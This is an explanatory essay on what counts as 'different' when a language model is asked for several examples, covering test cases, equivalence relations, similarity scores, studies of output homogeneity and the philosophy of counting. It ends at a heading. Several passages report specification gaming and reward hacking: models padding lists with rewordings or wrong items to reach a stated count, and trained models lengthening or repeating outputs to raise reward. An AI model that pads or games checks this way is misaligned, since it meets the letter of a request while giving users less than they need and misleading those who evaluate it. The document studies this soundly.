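# Defining "different" when an AI is asked for several examples or solutions

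## What does a request for "N different" items leave undefined?

People often ask a language model for several things, such as ten software test cases, five headline ideas, or three ways to solve an equation. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they have one model write thousands of practice tasks to train another. These requests state how many items to produce but seldom define what makes two items different. The person asking can therefore receive the number requested with very little variety, because ten paraphrases of one idea are different strings of text but, for nearly every purpose, the same idea.

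A distinctness clause is the part of an instruction that states when two items count as different. Even researchers who want variety tend to leave it out. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that two existing methods for drawing varied answers from a model both ask for "different" or "diverse" responses without saying what the word means for the task.

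### Ten triangles, counted four ways

The gap is easiest to see with a small program. It reads three whole numbers, takes them as the side lengths of a triangle, and prints whether the triangle is scalene (all sides different), isosceles (two sides equal) or equilateral (all sides equal). The exercise comes from Glenford Myers's textbook on software testing. In Virginia Tech's *Program Testing*, a classroom version, the program has a fourth answer, "not a triangle", for lengths such as 1, 2 and 5 that cannot close up. Suppose someone asks a model for ten different test inputs and the model returns these:

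(3,4,5), (4,3,5), (5,4,3), (6,8,10), (5,12,13), (7,8,9), (2,2,3), (3,2,2), (5,5,5), (1,1,1)

How many different inputs is that?

| Two inputs are the same if they have | Groups with more than one member | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the same numbers in the same order | none | 10 |
| the same sides in any order | (3,4,5), (4,3,5), (5,4,3); and (2,2,3), (3,2,2) | 7 |
| the same sides up to order and scale | as above, with (6,8,10) joining (3,4,5); and (5,5,5), (1,1,1) | 5 |
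| the same answer from the program | six scalene, two isosceles, two equilateral | 3 |

All four counts are correct, and the purpose of the request has to determine which one to use, because the phrase "ten different test inputs" fits them all. On a geometry worksheet, (3,4,5) and (5,4,3) are the same triangle, but a tester may have good reason to count them as different. Myers (1979), in *Test Case Generation Self-Assessment*, asks for three isosceles cases, with the unequal side in each possible position. In the ten inputs, the unequal side comes last in (2,2,3) and first in (3,2,2), but never in the middle. A faulty program that compares the first side with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, would therefore give the right answer on all ten inputs but call (2,3,2) scalene.

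A larger gap in the list is that every input is a valid triangle, so a program that never checks for impossible lengths would also pass. Brigham Young University's notes on the same exercise suggest testing several kinds of invalid input, including impossible side lengths, sides of length zero, negative sides and the wrong number of inputs. None of the four counts reveals the omission, because each only compares the items in the list with one another. Noticing a missing kind requires comparing the list with all the possible kinds. That is easy for the program's answers, since the list covers three of the four, but usually impossible for ideas or stories. People also miss kinds. According to Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, a set of course notes on Myers's book, highly qualified professional programmers think of only 7 or 8 of 14 possible test cases for this program on average.

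### Kinds of copy

An exact duplicate repeats an item character for character. The triangle list has no exact duplicates, and software can remove them from any list by comparing strings. A near-duplicate differs from another item only in details that do not matter for the purpose. In most tests of the triangle program, for example, (7,8,10) would be a near-duplicate of (7,8,9). When the items are sentences, a near-duplicate is often a paraphrase, such as "give first-time buyers money off" for "offer new customers a discount".

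Renaming or reordering the parts of an item produces a relabelled copy, such as (4,3,5) for (3,4,5) or a story retold with new names for its characters. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how many distinct answers models give, counts such a retelling as the same story if the plot is identical.

Two items are isomorphic if they have the same structure, so that renaming the parts of one turns it into the other. Every relabelled copy is isomorphic to its original, but two items can be isomorphic without either being copied from the other. For example, a logic puzzle about three friends and their pets can match a puzzle about three ships and their cargoes clue for clue, even if two people wrote them independently. The puzzles may share hardly any words, so comparing their wording would not reveal the match. The triangle (6,8,10) is not a relabelled copy of (3,4,5),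 because renaming sides cannot turn a 3 into a 6. It has the same shape at twice the size, so whether it counts as a copy depends on whether size matters.

Padding means reaching the requested number with items that add nothing to those already given, whether by accident or by what might be called a strategy.

### Sameness that can be counted by

A count needs a yes-or-no notion of sameness, and some notions will not do. The ones that always work are what mathematicians call equivalence relations. A relation "is the same as" is an equivalence relation if it is

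- reflexive: every item A is the same as itself;
- symmetric: if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A;
- transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

An equivalence relation sorts the items into non-overlapping groups called equivalence classes. Two items are in the same class exactly when the relation holds between them. The number of different items in a list is then the number of classes that have at least one member on it.

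Treating two triangles as the same when their sides differ only in order gives an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because leaving the sides where they are is a (trivial) reordering, symmetric because any reordering can be undone, and transitive because one reordering followed by another is again a reordering. The same argument works for renaming characters or for enlarging and shrinking.

Mathematicians use the phrase "up to" to name a kind of difference they are ignoring. The ten inputs contain seven different ones up to order, and five up to order and scale. The phrase keeps distinctness clauses short, but some instructions contain such a clause without using the phrase. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a study that uses constraints software can verify, includes the instruction that every word in a text must be unique, "case-insensitive".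 This means unique up to capitalization, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same word.

The counts in the table fall from row to row because each relation merges some classes of the one before and splits none. Two inputs that differ only in order also agree up to order and scale, and two inputs that agree up to order and scale get the same answer from a correct program. A relation can also merge some classes while splitting others. Counting by perimeter gives six different inputs. It groups (6,8,10) with (7,8,9), because both have a perimeter of 24, but separates (3,4,5) from (6,8,10), which differ only in scale.

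Of the three properties, a loose notion of sameness is most likely to lack transitivity. Suppose two triangles count as the same if they differ in only one side, and by no more than 1. Then (7,8,9) is the same as (7,8,10), and (7,8,10) is the same as (7,8,11), but (7,8,9) and (7,8,11) are different. The three triangles therefore do not fall into classes, and one could defend counting them as one item or two.

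### Scores in place of an exact test

For triangles a few lines of code can decide sameness exactly. Nobody has such a procedure for slogans or plots, and the usual substitute is a similarity score. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One then treats two embeddings *a* and *b* as arrows from a common starting point and computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

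cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the arrow *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Whoever runs the comparison picks a threshold, perhaps 0.9, and treats any two items that score above it as duplicates.

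The same arithmetic can be tried on the triangle inputs, which are lists of numbers, though not embeddings. (3,4,5) and (6,8,10) score exactly 1, because the cosine ignores the length of the vectors. (3,4,5) and (5,4,3), two orderings of one triangle, score 46/50, or 0.92. (7,8,9), which is scalene, and (1,1,1), which is equilateral, score 0.995. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore merge the scalene and equilateral triangles, which the program must tell apart, and would count the two orderings of one triangle as different items. Text embeddings work much better on text than this measure does on triangles, but they have the same kind of problem, because items can be close by the general measure and still differ in the one respect that matters for the task.

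Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators judge whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a meaningful way. The rank correlation between those judgements and embedding distance was about 0.8, which is fairly good for such a crude measure, but it was only 0.43 on questions with a single correct answer, where a change of wording should not count as a difference. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that word overlap and embedding similarity can overstate the difference between paraphrases or miss a real difference in meaning. They instead call two answers functionally equivalent when someone who has seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. This is much closer to what a person asking for ten ideas wants, but applying it takes judgement. The classifier they trained on 1,000 labelled pairs agreed with the human label on 79% of 100 further pairs.

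### Why the missing clause is a loophole

Counting items is much easier than deciding whether they are different. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, the check for a bulleted list of "exactly N items" counts the lines that begin with a dash. The same study can also check for exactly N distinct numbers, but only because it is always clear whether two whole numbers are the same. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, separates constraints that simple lexical rules can check, such as a word count or number of paragraphs, from those that need a language model as judge, such as tone, style or structure. By that division, a simple rule can check whether a response to a request for "ten different ideas" contains ten items, but a language model has to judge whether they are different.

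The number in the request is therefore enforced more strictly than the difference. If the request is for ten ideas, a list of six unrelated ideas fails the count, but adding four rewordings of those ideas makes it pass. The padded list also satisfies a literal reading of "different", since no two entries have exactly the same wording. Scoring lists this way rewards padding and penalises a shorter list without repeats.

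*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The paper points out that it is easy to miss a criterion when specifying an outcome, which leaves the specification so broad that a degenerate solution may satisfy it. In a request for N different items, the missing criterion is what counts as different.

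*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) provides direct evidence that a stated number influences a model's output. Barali and Paudel asked eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to extract items from documents, and the description of the output format set a minimum number of items. In an example they chose as an illustration, an email contained one request and the minimum was three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

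When documents had too few items to meet the minimum, showing the minimum without enforcing it raised the share of lists longer than the true count from 34.5% to 55.4%, and the share with exactly the stated number of entries from 5.6% to 35.5%. The minimum did not lengthen lists when documents had enough items, so the shortage of true items seems to be the cause. This result only partly applies to requests for ideas or test cases, because extraction is a different task from invention. Barali and Paudel also exclude repeats from their count, so they measured padding with wrong items rather than copies.

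### Narrow output and learned padding

A model may pad a list because of mode collapse, in which its answers concentrate on a few typical ones although many are valid. Its seventh and eighth ideas are then versions of the first. Or it may have learned in training that padding raises its reward. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward by a route the designers did not intend. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AffectGPT-R1*, trained a model to name the emotions in a video under a scoring rule that disregarded synonyms. The rule did not penalize extra words, and they might match the right label, so the model's lists grew long. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for its critiques began repeating identical ones.

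A reader cannot tell from a single list whether a model has learned to pad its answers or merely has a narrow output, since (3,4,5), (4,3,5), (5,4,3) looks the same either way. The course of training is more informative. If padding grows during training while the reward climbs, the model probably learned it, and a better-worded request may do little against it. Lian and colleagues changed the scoring rule, cutting the reward for any list longer than the correct one. If the model's output is merely narrow, there is no such incentive to remove, and it makes more sense to start by naming the kind of difference wanted in the request.

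## How often do models return copies, and why?

In an early count of copies, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as making language models more factual. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the same topic. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of non-duplicates fell from batch to batch and their running total eventually levelled off, so a longer run would have added very few.

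Si and colleagues had tried to prevent duplicates by including in each prompt ten papers picked at random from the most relevant literature, the titles of all the ideas so far, and a request not to repeat them. However, there is no human figure to compare with the 5%, because the 49 experts who wrote ideas for the study wrote only one each. Nobody knows how many duplicates 4,000 experts would produce on so narrow a topic. The count also depends on the threshold, which Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs of ideas, and the model is now more than two years old.

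### Separate requests and single lists

Someone who wants ten ideas can ask for one idea in each of ten separate conversations, or for all ten in one conversation. Both methods can produce copies, but for different reasons, and the rate of copies measured with one method is weak evidence of the rate with the other.

In separate conversations with the same prompt, every answer is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, and the model has no access to its earlier answers. Suppose there are *m* possible answers, all different, and the model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Answer *i* is missing from *k* draws with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ, so the expected number of different answers is

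E = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᵏ] + [1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ] + … + [1 − (1 − *p*ₘ)ᵏ]

Even a model that is equally likely to give any of several answers will repeat some across separate conversations. With 10 equally likely answers, ten draws give 6.5 different ones on average, and with 100, they give 9.6. If one answer has probability 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, ten draws give about 3 different answers. Some copies are therefore due to chance, and only a count of different answers well below what the number of good answers would allow suggests mode collapse.

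In a single list, the model writes each item with the earlier items in its context. That makes exact repeats easy to avoid, so the copies that remain are presumably more often paraphrases and relabelled copies. Si and colleagues' experiment falls between the two situations because the ideas came from many calls to the model, but each call included the titles of the earlier ideas.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared people who used ChatGPT to find ideas with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with suggestions for creative work. Each person's ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but the ideas of different ChatGPT users resembled one another more. Someone who sees ten reasonably different ideas in one conversation can't tell from it that other people got similar ones.

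### Copies across separate requests

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found an extreme case of repetition when they reanalysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. The original experiments randomly assigned people to work with ChatGPT, with web search or without help, and the answers written with ChatGPT scored as more creative, according to *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* by Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% in the human-only group. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

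The 6% figure counts "unique" ideas, a stricter standard than "not a duplicate" in Si and colleagues' count. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports the same result as 94% of ideas sharing overlapping concepts, which suggests that an idea was unique only if it overlapped with no other. That rule excludes every member of a group of copies, whereas Si and colleagues' rule counts the first. Ignoring order, only five of the ten triangle inputs in the previous section are unique, but Si and colleagues' rule would count seven different triangles. We therefore can't work out from the 6% how many different toys the ChatGPT users invented.

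The definition of a unique concept is also in some doubt. Axios' *Study* describes one as a group of one or more ideas that overlaps with no other idea in the set, so the nine castles could together count as one unique concept. It also reports that the people who used web search, rather than those without any help, had the most unique concepts. I would not rely on the exact figures, but the toy task is not the only evidence for the direction of the result.

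Across all tasks, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left little room for variety. Participants also tended to type similar prompts, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so some of the similarity came from the people rather than the model.

Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six current models, drawing ten independent answers from each model to each of 1,000 open-ended questions. Another language model grouped the answers that were functionally equivalent, as Zhang and colleagues do in *NoveltyBench*. Out of ten answers, GPT-6-Sol gave 3.67 different ones on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 3.58, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest of the six, gave 2.30. GPT-6-Sol's average is close to the 3.8 that the formula above gives for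 ten draws from only four equally likely answers, although the model may well have more than four answers and give some of them much more often than others.

Repetition on ordinary questions is probably worse than this, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that invite variety. They had a model answer each candidate question five times and computed the entropy of the resulting classes,

H = −(*q*₁ log₂ *q*₁ + *q*₂ log₂ *q*₂ + …)

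where *q*ⱼ is the share of answers in class *j*. Entropy is 0 when all answers fall into one class and rises as they spread out. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if its entropy exceeded 1.4 bits. For five answers, a split of 2, 2 and 1 passes (1.52 bits) but a split of 3, 1 and 1 does not (1.37 bits). Every question in the benchmark had therefore already produced at least three different answers in five attempts.

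*MemBubble* mainly studies memory, which is software that stores information from a user's past conversations and adds the relevant parts to later prompts. With memory switched on, GPT-6-Sol's average number of different answers fell to between 2.16 and 2.81, depending on the memory system. Across all the models and memory systems, the share of questions on which all ten answers were equivalent rose from about 6% to about 34%. Each question concerned the same category as one of the user's preferences but a different situation, so the preference did not settle the answer. Supplying the complete conversation history instead had little effect on GPT-6-Sol (3.54 different answers), which suggests that the narrowing comes from how memory systems select and present preferences. Because only the memory changed, the experiment shows directly that memory is one cause of repetition.

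In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity without sorting answers into classes. They collected 50 answers per question from each of 25 models, using 100 questions based on real user requests. For each model and question, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this only gives a sense of the scale, because two answers to the same question share a topic and would score higher than a random pair even if they had nothing else in common.

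Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers, they formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The plot reduces each embedding to two dimensions, so it may hide finer differences. Two of the Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found that different chatbots gave highly similar answers to creative tasks.

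Meincke recommends putting the same problem to five models to get more variety. Given these results, five models are unlikely to produce five times as many ideas as one. Asking all five may still help, because answers that are similar on average can include some that only one model gives.

### Copies with earlier answers in view

Si and colleagues' result suggests that showing models their earlier answers does not solve the problem of repetition, so being unable to see those answers is probably not the only cause. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this more closely by varying what AI agents could see while writing research proposals. Each group of agents wrote 300 proposals in one of four fields. A language model divided every proposal into five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), and another compared it part by part with the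 proposals most like it. The diversity score is 100% minus the share of parts that also appeared in at least one of those similar proposals, with matches on rare parts, such as a research plan, counting more than matches on common ones.

The table gives the scores for one of the six models, Qwen3.8-27B, rounded to whole percentages. The last column shows the same measure for papers that human researchers published in 2026.

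| Field | No topic, working alone | Assigned topic, working alone | Assigned topic, later agents see earlier proposals | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 32 | 74 | 78 | 85 |
| Code generation | 46 | 67 | 67 | 87 |
| World models | 37 | 66 | 66 | 84 |
| Automated research | 18 | 59 | 64 | 88 |

Giving each agent a topic raised the score by 21 to 42 points. Also letting agents see earlier proposals changed it by −1 to +5 points. Most of the difference between the first and third columns comes from the topics, so comparing only those two would greatly overstate the effect of visibility. The test of visibility is fairly weak, though, because the agents worked in two rounds of 150 and only the second round had earlier proposals to look at.

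No group of proposals scored as well as the human papers, although the best came within half a point in machine learning systems. The comparison may even make the models look better than they are, because the human collections contain between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, against 300 proposals, and a paper in a larger collection is more likely to have a close match.

### Different ideas of the same kind

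A set of ideas can also lack variety without containing any copies. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. A language model then assigned every idea, human or machine, one of seven motives and one of seven methods.

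The motive of connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence accounted for 12.1% of the human ideas, but for 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

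TV(P, Q) = ½ (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + …)

The distance between the two distributions is the fraction of ideas that would have to change label for them to match. For motives, it was 0.35 for the closest model and 0.52 for the furthest.

The models repeat themselves a great deal if two ideas with the same motive count as the same idea. But few people who ask for different ideas have that rule in mind. An idea for connecting two theories of superconductivity and one for connecting two kinds of compiler would share only a label. Each idea also started from a different set of papers, so the study doesn't measure how often a model repeats itself on the same prompt.

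Part of the difference may come from the study's set-up. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to find gaps across the supplied papers, which is close to asking them to connect the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the model ideas had gone through no comparable selection.

### What training does to the distribution

The narrowness can be traced to how a model picks an answer. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the scores of two tokens differ by *g*, the first is e^(*g*/*T*) times as likely as the second, where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user can often adjust. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, but if *g* is very large, the model still picks the first token over the second almost every time at any ordinary temperature.

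Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of this size in GPT-4o. When they told it in 200 separate calls to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A every time. Its answer switched to B when they swapped the probabilities, so the instruction affected its choice but didn't produce the requested proportions. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

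On some of these tasks the gap between the two highest logits was more than 14. At a temperature of 1, that makes the top option over a million times as likely as the second. For a ratio of 70 to 30, the gap divided by the temperature (*g*/*T*) must equal ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the developer allows a maximum of 2.

The same model came much closer to the requested distribution when it could give the whole distribution in one answer. The average total variation distance was 0.52 for separate draws, but 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of examples in the right proportions or for the probabilities themselves. This is the clearest evidence that separate requests and single lists give different results. However, the options were fixed in advance and a correct list had to repeat them, so the result does not show that a list of ten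 ideas will contain ten different ones.

Jang and colleagues then looked for the stage of training at which the trouble arises. Developers first train a base model to predict text and afterwards tune it to follow instructions. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average distance from the requested distribution was greater after tuning:

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
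|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Additional training alone does not explain this. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, but without instruction tuning, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from every training stage, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training with automatically checked rewards.

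In the most direct test, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the weight difference between a tuned model and its base model to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern. This is good experimental evidence that instruction tuning makes repeated draws less varied, at least in small models choosing among a few options.

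The gap between base and tuned models is weaker evidence against any particular part of the tuning than against tuning as a whole. The stages in OLMo-2 build on one another, so their separate effects are unknown. Preference training cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appeared in Mistral, whose developers describe its tuning as training on example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback. All three base models also failed both tasks with five unequal options, so tuning seems to amplify a tendency that was already present.

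### Why tuning would favour one answer

Rewards may have this effect because most reward schemes score one answer at a time, which, as Jang and colleagues point out, makes repeating the single best answer optimal. Suppose raters give the river metaphor 8.1 points on average, the weaver metaphor 8.0 and a third metaphor 7.9. A model that always offers the river metaphor averages 8.1 points per answer, while one that rotates among the three averages 8.0. The raters may not want repetition, but the reward gives no credit for variety. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation by training models under different rewards, so it remains an inference.

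Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, also suspect tuning. They define generative monoculture as output that is narrower in some chosen respect than the human-written data for the same task. Comparing output with that data helps to rule out the explanation that models repeat themselves because the text they learned from was uniform. For 742 books, they compared Goodreads reviews with reviews that models wrote. A book's average sentiment in the human reviews ranged from almost entirely negative to entirely positive. For Llama-2-chat, the averages were mostly above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even books that had divided their readers received praise.

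Changing the temperature, other sampling settings or the prompt did not restore the variety. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably alignment training, the part of tuning that adapts a model to human preferences, but they present the link to human feedback as a conjecture. Most developers keep their training data secret, so the comparison also relies on a guess: it uses collections of human text that the models had very likely been trained on.

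People sometimes want narrow output. In the same study, GPT-4's solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than human solutions, but they were also more often correct and efficient. The smaller range doesn't matter to a user who needs one working program, but it is a problem for someone who asks for five different algorithms. It might also be a problem for an industry in which many companies run similar code with the same weakness.

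Tuning may explain why one model repeats itself, but it does not alone explain why models from different companies choose the same river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that some models' training data may include text written by other models. They tested neither suggestion, and they say the causes remain unclear because the companies do not disclose enough about their training.

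Applying findings from separate requests to padded lists is also an inference. The ideas generated in Si and colleagues' study suggest that a model that runs short of answers often produces new versions of earlier ones, even when the prompt tells it not to repeat itself.

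## Which differences should count?

Whether a model's eighth idea is new or just a version of the first depends on which differences count. Suppose a teacher asks for six different arithmetic problems and receives these:

- A: Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does Ann have now?
- B: ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more how many apples does ann have now
- C: Ben has 3 pears and buys 4 more. How many pears does Ben have now?
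- D: Ann buys 4 apples to add to the 3 she has. How many apples does Ann have now?
- E: Ann has 5 apples and buys 2 more. How many apples does Ann have now?
- F: Ann has 7 apples and eats 4. How many apples does Ann have now?

The table lists six notions of sameness, ordered roughly from the finest, which treats the fewest items as the same, to the coarsest. Normalising, in the second row, means removing unimportant differences by a fixed rule before comparing.

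| Notion of sameness | What it means for these problems | Merged items | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| same string | identical characters | none | 6 |
| same after normalising | identical apart from capitals and punctuation | A, B | 5 |
| same up to relabelling | as above, and up to the names of people and fruit | A, B, C | 4 |
| same meaning | the same story about the same person and fruit | A, B, D | 4 |
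| same use to the reader | practice in the same sum | A, B, C, D | 3 |
| same underlying approach | both solved by adding, or both by subtracting | A, B, C, D, E | 2 |

### Finer and coarser relations

One equivalence relation is coarser than another, and the other finer, if it merges some of the other's classes and splits none. Moving to a coarser relation can lower the count of different examples but never raise it, as with the triangle inputs.

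Comparing strings first can save work. If a list of ten items has only eight different strings, it has at most eight different items under every other relation too, so nobody needs to compare meanings. If ten items take ten different approaches, they are also ten different strings.

The rule does not cover two relations when neither is finer than the other, as with relabelling and meaning. Problems A and C are the same up to relabelling but have different stories, while A and D have the same story but cannot be made to match by renaming. Both relations give a count of 4, but they exclude different items.

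A teacher who wants to exclude both kinds of copy needs a relation coarser than either of these two, such as "practice in the same sum". Counting two problems as the same if either relation holds doesn't work, because the combined relation is not transitive. C is the same as A, and A is the same as D, but C and D differ in both story and wording. Requiring both relations to hold does give an equivalence relation, but a finer one, with five classes.

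Which of two rows draws finer distinctions can vary elsewhere in the table too. Normalising text usually preserves its meaning, but ignoring capitals treats "Polish" and "polish" as the same word. For this teacher, comparing programs by approach draws fewer distinctions than comparing them by use, but someone who only needs a list of names sorted may find two programs with different algorithms equally useful.

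### Counting needs a kind of thing to count

Gottlob Frege made a similar point about all counting in *The Foundations of Arithmetic*. If he hands someone a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number of these", the person can't tell whether to count cards, complete packs or the honour cards of a particular game. *Identity and Cardinality* (Alston and Bennett, 1984) quotes the passage and explains Frege's conclusion that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", and not to the pile itself.

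Texts have the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* discusses how many words are in Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose". The line has ten words if every occurrence counts, four if repeated strings count once, and three if "Rose" and "rose" are the same word.

A request for "ten ideas" names a kind of thing, but "idea" is much less help in counting than "card". Philosophers call some nouns sortals, and on one characterization listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sortal gives a criterion for counting the items of its kind. "Card" does this well, but "idea" does not, because although the word has a plural, there is no agreed rule for where one idea ends and the next begins.

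Peter Geach extended Frege's point from counting to identity. He held that "x is the same as y" is incomplete without a noun, as in "x is the same coin as y". If a jeweller melts down a gold coin and makes another from the metal, the new coin is the same gold as the old one but not the same coin.

Alston and Bennett reject this view, along with the claim that all counting depends on a concept. They argue that yesterday's thunderstorm, President Reagan and Syracuse University are three, whether or not anyone has a noun that covers them. On their account, "the same gold but not the same coin" only clarifies whether the speaker was referring to the gold or the coin. *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts* also denies that Geach's thesis follows from Frege's.

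Whichever view is right, a person who asks for a list of ideas still has to decide which differences count. Alston and Bennett's argument assumes that the speaker has already picked out definite things, but "the idea in line 4" doesn't pick out a definite thing until someone decides whether, for example, the intended audience is part of the idea.

Airlines decide what counts as a different passenger when they count someone who flies twice as two passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) remarks that this way of counting is up to the airlines and is not a matter of logic.

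### Similar in what respect?

Asking for ideas that are not too similar still leaves "similar" to be defined. Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respect. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

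Counting shared properties does not help either, at least if any set of things defines a property. In a world of *n* things, a set that contains two given things may or may not contain each of the other *n* − 2, so any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the six arithmetic problems were the whole world, every pair would share 2⁴ = 16 properties, and A would be as similar to the subtraction problem F as to B, its own unpunctuated copy.

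Goodman argues that the importance of a property changes with the context. This is a problem for the obvious proposal to count only important properties, on the grounds that most of those sets interest no one. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight and a passenger by owner and destination. Of three glasses, the two with colourless liquid look most alike, but if one of them holds water, the other hydrochloric acid, and the third water with red dye, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

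Goodman claimed that similarity is too changeable to be useful. Psychologists have since answered him with models in which the weight of each feature varies with context, but someone still has to specify the context.

Goodman adds that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" is superfluous. A request for "dissimilar ideas for different groups of customers" means little more than a request for "ideas for different groups of customers".

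He also warns against assuming that things which are alike in pairs must all share a property. If one disc is red and blue, another blue and yellow, and a third yellow and red, any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. The same can be true of fundraising ideas, such as a concert for students in the town hall, an online quiz for students and an online concert for pensioners. Any two of these have something in common, but the three are not all versions of one idea.

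### Ask what the items are for

Which differences count usually depends on what the person will do with the list. A practical test is whether the list would be any worse for that use if one item were replaced with a second copy of another. If it would not, the two items are the same for that purpose.

Zhang and colleagues give five replies from GPT-4o to a request for a name for a dappled-gray filly: "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" (twice), "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". An owner choosing from this list would lose nothing if "Silver Mist" replaced "Silvermist", but might miss "Luna Mist" if it were dropped, so for that owner the list has three different names. An owner who has already ruled out silvery or moonlit names would find nothing new after the first. The eight human answers were Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

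The test has to apply to the list as a whole, because two items can be interchangeable on their own and still both be worth including. For example, either of two equally good restaurants will do for dinner, but listing both is more useful than listing the first one twice, because the first may be full.

If each item has a definite outcome for the purpose, such as the sum a pupil practises, "has the same outcome" is always an equivalence relation. Transitivity can fail when the purpose depends on a difference being large enough to notice, as it did for triangles that counted as the same when one side differed by at most 1.

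For some purposes, answers should not vary at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistency is crucial in medical and legal uses, where people rely on correct answers, and that even someone asking for the best car to buy may want the same answer each time.

The test's main weakness is that applying it requires knowing the purpose, but a model or benchmark often has only the request. Researchers have taken at least three approaches to this problem.

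### One standard for all requests

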